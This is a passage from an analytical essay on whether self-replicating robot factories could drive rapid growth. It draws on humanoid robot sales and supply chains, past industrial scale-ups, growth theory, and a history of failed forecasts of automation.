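Capacity figures are a poor guide to how many robots a company makes. By the end of 2025 UBTECH could build full-size humanoids at a rate of more than 6,000 a year, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, but it sold 1,079 that year. In the first half of 2026 it sold 921, less than a third of what it could build in six months at that rate. The Liuzhou plant adds capacity, but UBTECH was not using all the capacity it already had. To reach its target of 10,000 robots in 2026, UBTECH would have had to build most of them in the second half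 of the year.

Sales figures also depend on what counts as a humanoid. HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026) ranks UBTECH first in the world, with 16,123 humanoids sold in six months. All but 921 of them were smaller models, which brought in only about 2,150 yuan (some $300) each, judging by UBTECH's accounts. These are educational toys and desktop robots that could not do factory work.

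*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) counts about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (Wiley Industry News, 2026) reports that the market research firm Interact Analysis counts more than 20,000 produced that year, ten times as many as in 2024. *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard) reports that another firm, Counterpoint, puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000 and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Humanoids are still few on any of these counts, but their number is growing much faster than that of ordinary industrial robots.

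Most humanoid robots do no productive work. Interact Analysis found that only about 10 percent were in real-world use, mainly in small trials, which would be some 2,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, says research institutions and companies bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025 to study them or to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were trying out single- or double-digit numbers in their plants, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. AgiBot, the Chinese company that leads Counterpoint's ranking, announced its 15,000th robot in June 2026, when a little over a thousand of its robots were at work in industry, shops and services.

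Prices are falling but remain well above what the optimistic growth calculations assume. UBTECH's revenue per full-size humanoid, including services, fell from about 760,000 yuan in 2025 to 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) in the first half of 2026. That is still three times the robot price in Binder's model. Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of models sold. UBTECH (2026) sells a series of cheaper companion robots from 119,800 yuan (about $17,000), but the series includes a version with only part of a body.

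Even a tenfold increase in costs only slows growth in Binder's model, so reliability is probably the larger obstacle today. A $90,000 robot that did the work of four people around the clock would be a bargain, but even a cheap robot is a poor purchase if it needs a person beside it.

### Parts from outside

UBTECH's accounts give a rough idea of closure by value. In the first half of 2026 the company used 359 million yuan of materials and drew 202 million yuan of goods from stock, while everything it sold cost 702 million yuan. Materials would make up about half of that cost if the goods from stock were all UBTECH's own earlier work, and four-fifths if they were all materials. These figures cover the whole company, which also sells lawnmowers and cat litter boxes, and some of the materials went into research.

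If bought-in materials and parts account for 50 to 80 percent of a humanoid robot's cost, each yuan spent on them would yield only 1.25 to 2 yuan of robots, even if robots did everything else. At 95 percent closure, each yuan would yield 20 yuan of robots.

UBTECH's vice president Pang Jianxin told Global Times that making complex components in large quantities would be extremely difficult without Chinese suppliers, unless the company gave up its cost advantage. Interact Analysis estimates that Chinese companies made over 90 percent of the humanoid robots produced in 2025.

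After examining these supply chains in 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that industry could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand were strong. The parts most likely to limit production were actuators (the units of motor and gearing that move the joints), the precision screws inside some of them, and magnets. The table compares Epoch AI's estimate with Bank of America's forecast of actual shipments, which The Straits Times also reports. Growth starts from the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026.

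| Estimate for 2030 | Humanoids a year | Increase over 2026 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, expected shipments | 1.2 million | 24-fold | 10.5 months |
| Epoch AI, low end of possible production | 5 million | 100-fold | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, high end of possible production | 15 million | 300-fold | 6 months |

If both are right, demand will limit the number of humanoids in 2030 more than components will. All three rows also imply doubling times as short as those Binder and Forethought calculated for a fully automated economy, even though people would still run nearly all the factories. Sales of a new product can grow this quickly because they start from almost nothing and its suppliers already serve much larger industries. Rapid growth in humanoid shipments is therefore not evidence that robots are reproducing themselves.

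The supply of components would limit that kind of growth. XPeng's IRON can move in 76 independent ways. If each needed its own actuator, building 5 million such robots a year would take 380 million actuators. Makers of electric cars, drones and factory equipment want many of the same motors and magnets, and the magnets depend on the scarce dysprosium described earlier. Making many more precision screws would first require more grinding machines, which themselves contain precision screws.

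Robots are doing more of the assembly of robots in these factories, but people still run the earlier stages of production. None of the factories mines ore, refines metal, makes chips or builds machine tools, and none could build the arms, vehicles and test equipment it uses. A factory where robots ground the screws and wound the motors for new robots would be a larger step towards NASA's phase C than another assembly line, even one with few workers.

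## How fast earlier technologies and industries expanded

Humanoid robots are too new to show how long a large industry takes to multiply its output, but older industries left good records. Some doubled production every few months when demand was high enough, while some inventions took decades to spread. Speed depended largely on where the workers and machines came from, and on whether customers first had to rebuild their own plants.

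### American aircraft and ships in the Second World War

American aircraft makers produced 64 times as much by weight in 1944 as in 1939, according to *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024), so their output doubled every ten months on average. The number of planes rose even faster, from 921 warplanes in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, but this count treats a small trainer the same as a heavy bomber.

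The monthly figures in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944) show where the growth came from. The table gives the weight of airframes and spare parts the government accepted, and the last column gives the doubling time implied by growth since the previous row.

| Month | Weight accepted (million pounds) | Workers, including subcontractors | Pounds per worker | Doubling time |
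|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | 3.4 | 162,000 | 21 | – |
| December 1941 | 13.5 | 356,000 | 38 | 5.5 months |
| December 1942 | 41.2 | 913,000 | 45 | 7.5 months |
| December 1943 | 86.4 | 1,168,000 | 74 | 11 months |
| May 1944 | 102.4 | 1,063,000 | 96 | 20 months |

Aircraft output rose 30-fold because the industry had 6.6 times as many workers and each produced 4.6 times as much. The workers came from elsewhere in the economy or from outside paid work. Women's share of the workforce in airframe plants rose from about 5 percent in January 1942 to 40 percent in August 1944. At the peak, car companies such as Buick, Ford and Packard managed half of all workers in engine plants. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Survey of Current Business* notes that the government required manufacturers to convert their plants to war production.

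This supply of workers was limited. West Coast airframe makers told the government in 1943 that they could provide planes or recruits for the army, but not both. Output per worker stayed flat from spring 1942 to early 1943, while the workforce more than doubled, probably because so many workers were new. Robots that share software would not need this time to learn the job, although their plants would still have faults to find and fix.

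U.S. shipbuilding grew even faster. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1945) gives a goal of 24 million tons of cargo capacity for 1942 and 1943 combined, 21 times what yards delivered in 1941, so the 1941 total was about 1.1 million tons. Yards delivered over 19 million tons in 1943, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Ship Yards* (1945), so output doubled about every six months between 1941 and 1943.

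The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1943) explains how American shipbuilding expanded and sped up. The country had 10 yards that could build large ocean-going ships in 1936 and 39 in June 1943. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery. The average fell to 105 days in July 1942 and a little over 50 a year later. Builders welded instead of riveting, made large sections of hull in advance, and avoided design changes.

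Deliveries then fell from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the next six months, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1944). The yards were switching to faster ships, and the number they could build depended mainly on the supply of turbines and gears. Robot makers would face the same problem with precision screws and magnets.

The economy as a whole grew far more slowly. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* reports that industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, while gross national product rose by 52 percent. At those rates, industrial output would double about every three years and the economy about every eight. An industry can double in ten months if the rest of the economy supplies it with people, steel and machines. Self-replicating factories could expand that way while they were small, but later they would have to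 make those inputs themselves.

Machine-tool makers resembled a self-replicating factory more closely than aircraft or ship builders did, because making machine tools requires machine tools. Their shipments rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling every 13 months, though higher prices accounted for part of the increase. Orders dropped once the war plants had their equipment. The wartime pace is close to Binder's doubling time for American industry with free labour, but the toolmakers still got their steel, motors and workers from outside.

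### Steel, cement, solar panels and a car plant

Peacetime industries have rarely grown that fast, but some kept going for much longer. The table puts them beside the wartime cases.

| Build-out | Start | Peak or latest figure | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merchant ships | 1.1 million tons in 1941 | 19 million tons in 1943 | 6 months |
| US aircraft, by weight | 1939 | 64 times as much in 1944 | 10 months |
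| Tesla's Shanghai plant | about 150,000 cars in 2020 | about 700,000 in 2022 | 11 months |
| Solar panels in use worldwide | 40 gigawatts in 2010 | almost 1,900 in 2024 | 2.5 years |
| Chinese steel | 130 million tonnes in 2000 | 1,065 million in 2020 | 6.5 years |
| Chinese cement | 600 million tonnes in 2000 | 2,500 million in 2014 | 7 years |

Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, which shows how quickly a factory can be built when the firm already knows what to build. Tesla was already making the same car in California. It also had loans from Chinese banks, experienced builders and parts suppliers, and quick approval from local officials. A firm copying its own factories would always know what to build, but it would have the other advantages only as long as builders and suppliers had spare capacity.

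China's steel industry is a better comparison for an industry that reinvests its output, since much of the steel went into new steelworks, power stations, machinery and buildings. China invested more than 40 percent of its output for most of the boom, moved millions of people from farms to factories and building sites, and imported iron ore from Australia and Brazil. Between 2000 and 2007 its steel output grew fast enough to double in under four years. That is a little slower than Binder's model economy at present working hours, which doubles every three years if people consume part of the output. The comparison gives some support to Binder's lower estimates but not to the higher ones, though China had to employ, feed and house people.

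Chinese cement output has fallen since 2014 because a country needs only so many new apartment blocks and motorways. Self-replicating factories would not face this kind of limit on demand as long as their owners wanted more factories, but they would once the owners turned to selling goods to households.

Solar panels come closest to copying themselves in one respect, since their electricity can help make more panels. According to Binder's figures, a power supply made of today's panels would need at least 13 months to double using only its own energy. The actual stock of panels took more than twice as long to double, and its growth depended on subsidies, Chinese bank loans and coal-fired electricity. Growth was therefore limited by how fast people could finance, build and install the equipment, rather than by energy.

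### Steam engines and electric motors

General-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, have usually changed the economy slowly. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850.

Workers in some trades felt the effects much earlier, sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. IMF (2025) describes how the spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which increased demand for cloth and raised weavers' wages. When factories later mechanised weaving, hand-loom weavers fell into poverty. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation likewise raises wages until machines take over too many of the remaining tasks.

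The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of the delay in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew quickly during the 1920s.

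David found several reasons for the forty-year wait. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. Most of the gain came later, when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter single-storey buildings. That required new plants, and owners did not want to scrap old ones that still worked. It also required cheap power from utilities, and architects and engineers who knew how to design such a factory.

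*The Great Reskill* tells the same story but wrongly claims that for forty years nobody realised the point was to build a different kind of factory. Engineers were already discussing the advantages of separate motors around 1900. Factories were slow to electrify mostly because it was expensive to replace serviceable plants. Fast-growing industries electrified sooner because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

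Self-replicating factories would be new plants with no old shafts to tear out, so the main cause of delay in David's account would not apply to their builders. The builders would still need time to learn how to lay out a plant without workers. The factories' customers could also face the delay David describes if they had to redesign their own operations to benefit from the products.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, but adopted newer ones sooner. Almost 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The internet took two years to reach about 20 percent.

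Trying a chatbot takes a minute and needs no new equipment, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast firms would install robots or reorganise around them. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, partly because firms take much longer to reorganise around a technology than people take to try it. The installed stock of industrial robots is growing 9 percent a year, which fits their view better than the chatbot figures do.

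### Jumps ahead of trend

Some technologies jump ahead of their earlier trend. To find out how often this happens, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases and ended up with data on 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). AI Impacts measured each jump as the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed.

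In AI Impacts' worked example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump amounts to 95 years of progress. AI Impacts also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be meaningful.

A study of past technology trends found 88 jumps that put progress at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, produced by 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be rarer in technology generally. The size of a jump also depends on how the earlier trend is extended. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the accelerating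 curve that fits earlier British warships.

Jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as size or speed. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all others. Four of the ten largest jumps involved crossing the Atlantic. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the record for Atlantic crossings until one could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop. When that happened in 1919, planes were already about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

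None of the ten jumps was in a price or an industry's total output, and only one seems to have quickly changed a civilian market. That was the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, which permanently cut the time to send a short message between New York and London from over a week to well under a day. The first cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words and failed within weeks. The steamship Great Eastern lost money for years until its owners sold it. Airlines began regular Atlantic flights only two decades after the first non-stop crossing. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives. The others were an Egyptian pyramid, a long-range gun, a ballistic missile, a bridge and a superconductor.

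Markets have also changed a great deal without any large jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

The pattern that applies best to self-replicating factories is therefore a lasting change in the growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 also jumped at the same time. Grace also notes that anyone watching rocket speeds could have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles made in 1957, because rockets were improving faster than planes from a lower base. Similarly, a self-replicating sector would look like a sudden break to someone who followed only total output, but not to someone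 who had been counting its factories.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of an invention is almost always of little practical use, and that progress then speeds up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for over 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa gives roughly even odds that at least one of the proposed patterns is mostly wrong, and computer chips are a counterexample to the claim that progress speeds up. If the patterns hold, the first self-replicating factory will be slow, import many parts and lose money, but its successors could improve quickly. A state could also skip the crude first version by spending heavily, as one did to make the first atomic bomb useful at once.

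### Hanson's growth modes

The world economy's growth rate has changed greatly only a few times. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson divides history into eras of roughly steady growth. The number of human hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming societies doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. Each change took less time than one doubling in the era before it. The hunting era lasted about nine doublings and the farming era about seven. Industry had reached ten when Hanson was writing, so another change may be due.

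If growth sped up by another factor of 60 to 250, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The article's estimate is a week to a month, which doesn't follow from its own figures. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign of it.

Hanson also suggests a cause. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, he writes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but nobody can produce workers that fast, and capital is of little use without them. He suggests that if factories could make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so. This is the growth model in which output is proportional to capital. Hanson may be right about the mechanism, but a monthly doubling looks too fast, because Binder's calculations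 for existing industry put the doubling time at four months or more.

The same argument counts against expecting a new era of growth from self-replicating factories that make goods but not labour. Hanson notes that in rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, while manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of American output. Even radical nanotechnology would only make capital for manufacturing much cheaper, so Hanson does not expect it to start a new era. Gains in one sector tend to be hard to see in total output. Hanson found no acceleration in the world figures for 1950 to 2003 due to any particular technology, despite television, jet travel and computers.

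Hanson uses the rarity of such changes to dismiss most other predictions of runaway growth. There are perhaps five known cases, counting two very speculative early ones, and thousands of imaginable feedback loops, so nearly all of those loops must fail to cause such a change. The same argument is a reason to doubt Hanson's own candidate, although growth theory supports it better than most. Only two of the past transitions are reasonably documented, which is very little evidence for predicting the size and timing of another.

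### Garfinkel's doubts about the old data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) examines a rival interpretation of the same history. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the growth rate has risen continuously since the beginnings of farming, in proportion to the size of the economy, because more people have more ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. If that trend had continued without pause, growth would have become infinite early in this century.

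Garfinkel found very little support for the idea that economic growth accelerated steadily through history. Most figures for growth before modern times are guesses. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The archaeological data that Garfinkel trusted more do not clearly show steady acceleration, and are slightly at odds with it. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a single change.

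This criticism only partly supports Hanson's theory. A single change of pace is close to what Hanson describes, but his doubling times for hunting and farming depend on the same kind of guesswork. If nobody knows how fast farming societies grew, it is unclear whether industry grew 20 or 60 times as fast.

One commenter agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but still defends continuous acceleration. The commenter argues that a theory with three separate growth rates should fit better because it has more numbers to adjust, yet it fits the fairly reliable data since 1500 badly. The slowdown of recent decades counts against both theories, but more against continuous acceleration.

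Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, argues that the choice between the two theories matters less than it appears, because both allow for much faster growth this century. He says the case for faster growth is somewhat weaker if past growth came in separate eras, since there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a pattern. Even in a cautious version of Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every two years, twenty doublings would take forty years.

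## Predictions of rapid automation, from the 1930s to 2026

Hanson's theory suggests that another jump in growth may be due, but it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong. Since the 1930s, economists, engineers and company bosses have made more specific predictions that machines would soon do most of the work, and most of their deadlines have passed. Those predictions failed for different reasons, only some of which would apply to factories that can copy themselves.

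### Forecasts that work would run out

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. That takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He thought people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected temporary "technological unemployment", with machines saving labour faster than people found new uses for it.

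*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) compared these predictions with American figures. Output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and about 39 in 1970, but then it stopped falling, and in 2012 it was 38.5 hours.

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Median family income grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3 percent a year after that, so the typical family had little extra income to trade for free time. Work also became less unpleasant as people left farms for offices, though Friedman doubts this can explain such a sudden halt. Working hours have fallen further in Germany, where the average worker works about 1,340 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 in the United States, but the German figure is still about 26 hours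 a week, well above the predicted fifteen.

The Technocrats, an American movement led by the self-styled engineer Howard Scott, expected a crisis much sooner. Scott claimed that machines had made it impossible to distribute goods through prices. In the alternative described in TIME's *Technocrat*, engineers would run the economy, and everyone would work about 12½ hours a week for twenty years and receive the same large income. Scott predicted that each depression would be worse than the last, according to TIME's *Technocrats*. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) warned that 30 million people might be out of work that year. In *Technocracy in Plain Terms* (1939), Technocracy Inc. still expected the price system to crash "within the next very few years".

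The Technocrats blamed machines for unemployment that the slump had caused. About 13 million Americans were unemployed in 1933, a quarter of the workforce. By 1944 war production had reduced unemployment to about 1 percent, and no later slump has been as bad. The Technocrats' data were also poor. According to Simon Fraser University's *Denouement*, the editor of the magazine *Iron Age* checked Scott's claim that output per iron worker had risen 650-fold, and the true figure was 23-fold over fifty years. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, Technocracy clubs may have had a quarter of a million members in early 1933, but the movement lost momentum after Scott gave a confused radio speech that January.

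A similar argument returned in 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote in a memorandum that computers combined with automatic machines had "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed ever less human labour. The committee expected private firms to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. It pointed out that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade while output per hour grew more than 3.5 percent a year. By its count, private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

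That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming by then. The commission's members included Robert Solow, whose growth model is described earlier. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the prediction of a "glut of productivity". It argued that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than output per hour and the labour force together, after allowing for shorter working hours. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising, so the commission blamed weak demand. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent.

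By the time the report appeared in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8 percent, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Private employers added about nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, partly because of spending on the Vietnam War. The commission also correctly expected no sharp break in technical progress within ten years. It suggested that progress might speed up, but productivity growth slowed after 1973. It advised that governments could always match new productive capacity with demand, which assumed that people would still be able to do some work that machines could not.

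Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables, questioned that assumption in 1983. He expected people to become less important in production, as horses had in farming after tractors arrived. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Leontief did not say when people would undergo a similar decline. But in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin estimated that computers and robots could let the American economy of 2000 make the same goods with about 20 million fewer workers than it would need without them.

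In 2000 the United States had more people in work than ever before, and unemployment was 4 percent. This does not contradict the estimate, which assumed a fixed list of goods, while the real economy used the saved labour to produce other things. Farm workers, unlike horses, could learn other jobs when tractors arrived. If machines could do every job, workers would be in a position much closer to that of the horses.

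### Forecasts that machines would soon do any job

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, predicting that cheap computers connected to instruments and motors would lead to "the factory without employees" (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that it might take only two if a war forced employers to replace mobilised workers quickly. He had already refused to advise a large company on such machines.

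The Korean War began ten months later, but mass unemployment did not follow. In 1969, at the end of Wiener's longer deadline, American unemployment was 3.5 percent. However, according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s.

Extracts from Wiener's 1950 book, quoted in Language Log's *AI panics*, help explain the error. Wiener thought engineers had effectively solved the problem of giving machines senses, because factories already had thermometers and light sensors that reported electrically. But a thermometer produces a single number, while a robot picking a bolt from a bin has to work out which shape is the bolt and how to grip it. *AI panics* concludes that Wiener seriously underestimated how hard it would be to recognise patterns,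 control complex robots and combine the two.

In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote a speech with Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. No machine came close by 1985 (AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon*).

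Simon had made a better forecast in 1960, when the editors of a book asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. According to Langlois (2002), *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, he answered that machines had taken over heavy labour and many simple repetitive tasks, but that people would keep an advantage in solving varied problems, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground to reach their work. Langlois thinks this forecast has held up remarkably well. It depends on comparative advantage, the principle that people keep the jobs at which they are least bad compared with machines, even if machines could do everything. Makers of humanoid robots are now trying to remove the advantages that Simon listed.

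According to Freitas and Merkle, in 1995 Raj Reddy, the head of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the challenges that would be within technological reach in twenty years. Eleven years after that deadline, the robot factories described earlier still buy half or more of each robot, by value, from outside suppliers. Reddy's colleague Hans Moravec predicted that by 2040 robots would be able to design and build automated factories that make better versions of the robots.

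Forecasts of molecular manufacturing failed in a similar way. Drexler told a US Senate hearing in 1992 that major applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler. Drexler said 2015, and Smalley, his later critic, said 2000. In the following decade the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the technology's risks, thought molecular manufacturing might arrive between 2010 and 2015 and almost certainly would by 2025. In 2026 researchers were still placing carbon atoms two at a time.

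For the later dates, supporters can fairly reply that nobody funded the large engineering programme these forecasts assumed, since governments spent their nanotechnology budgets mostly on materials and electronics. But more money might not have been enough, because the recent experiments show how much work it takes to make even one reaction reliable.

### Factories without workers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of the unmanned factory between 1973 and 1976. Freitas and Merkle report that the planned factory would use ten people in place of about 750 to make some 2,000 different parts, and that self-reproduction was an explicit goal. A seven-year national programme followed, costing 12 billion yen (then about $57 million). Its best-known result was Fanuc's robot-making plant of 1981. Fanuc expected the plant to produce $70 million of goods in the first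 year with 100 staff, and $300 million within five years with 200. The plant could run for one or two shifts a day with nobody present, but it was not profitable, and Fanuc eventually closed it. Fanuc opened a successor in 1998.

General Motors tried something similar on a much larger scale. Under Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981 to 1990, the company spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and machinery and planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990. Its showpiece, the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, opened in 1985. Some of the plant's robots painted each other instead of the cars, and others smashed windows. GM also built an axle plant in Michigan with almost no workers, which it closed within a few years. GM's share of the American car market fell from about 46 percent to 35 percent during the decade.

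GM's joint plant with Toyota in Fremont, California, was old and had far fewer robots than Hamtramck, but it used Toyota's methods of organising work. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. Better organisation was a cheaper way to save labour than robots, which needed exactly placed parts and could not handle small variations.

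Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and had similar problems there. In July 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected a highly automated line to be making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Tesla made 793 in the last week of December. One robot, meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, kept failing to pick them up, and Tesla eventually discovered that the cars didn't need the mats. In April 2018 Musk admitted that excessive automation was a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after adding a simpler assembly line in a tent outside.

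Musk has since set targets for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In June 2024 he expected more than a thousand to be working in Tesla's factories the following year, and in January 2025 he described a plan to build about 10,000 that year. Tesla fell far short, and in January 2026 Musk told investors that the robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. Robots that could do what people did in the Model 3 tent would remove the main obstacle to the earlier project, but Optimus has so far run into the same problem.

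### A factory in every home

Cheap desktop 3D printers, many of them descended from RepRap, set off another wave of forecasts around 2012. In *Makers* (2012), the journalist Chris Anderson argued that desktop manufacturing would do for objects what desktop printing had done for documents. *The Economist* announced a third industrial revolution the same year. Few of these forecasts had a firm deadline, but investors behaved as if change was close. In 2013 the printer company Stratasys agreed to pay about $400 million in shares for MakerBot, the best-known maker of home printers. Three years later MakerBot closed its Brooklyn factory and handed production to a contract manufacturer with plants in China.

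Home 3D printers have sold well since. The market research firm CONTEXT counted more than a million entry-level machines shipped in the first three months of 2025, but most households still buy nearly all their goods from factories. A home printer may take hours to make a plastic part that a moulding machine makes in seconds, and it cannot make most things that combine metal, fabric and electronics. The forecasters were roughly right that the printers would become cheap and common, but wrong that households would then make their own goods, because factory-made goods were cheaper.

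### The 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". "High risk" meant a probability above 70 percent. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using official ratings of how much dexterity, originality and social skill each job requires.

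Frey and Osborne estimated only which jobs machines could technically do, and wrote that they did not try to predict how many jobs would actually disappear. Newspapers nevertheless often reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within twenty years. Critics also questioned the method. In 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn studied the tasks within each occupation for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were highly automatable, because many people in occupations thought to be at high risk also do things a computer could not.

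The number of American payroll jobs rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024. The forecast period runs to 2033, so the technical estimate could still prove right. But an occupation can keep many workers even after machines can do much of the work. Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97 percent probability of computerisation, and shops already had self-service checkouts, but ten years later the country still had more than three million cashiers. Frey and Osborne may also have misjudged which jobs were safe, because they treated originality as a barrier to automation and AI models can now write and draw.

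### Why the forecasts failed

The table sorts these forecasts by the main reason they went wrong. It leaves out Leontief, who gave no date for the decline of human labour.

| Forecast | Deadline | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes's fifteen-hour week | 2030 | New demand for labour |
| Technocrats' collapse of the price system | Early 1940s | Slump mistaken for automation |
| Triple Revolution's end of private job creation | Late 1960s | New demand for labour |
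| Wiener's factory without employees | 1959–69 | Capability misjudged |
| Simon's machines for any human work | 1985 | Capability misjudged |
| General Motors' automated plants | 1990 | Capability and cost |
| Reddy's 95 percent self-replicating systems | 2015 | Capability misjudged |
| Molecular manufacturing | 2007–25 | Capability misjudged |
| Home 3D printing | None fixed | Cost |
| Frey and Osborne, as newspapers reported them | 2033 | Slow adoption and new demand |
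| Tesla's Model 3 line | End of 2017 | Capability and cost |
| Tesla's Optimus robots | 2025 | Capability misjudged |

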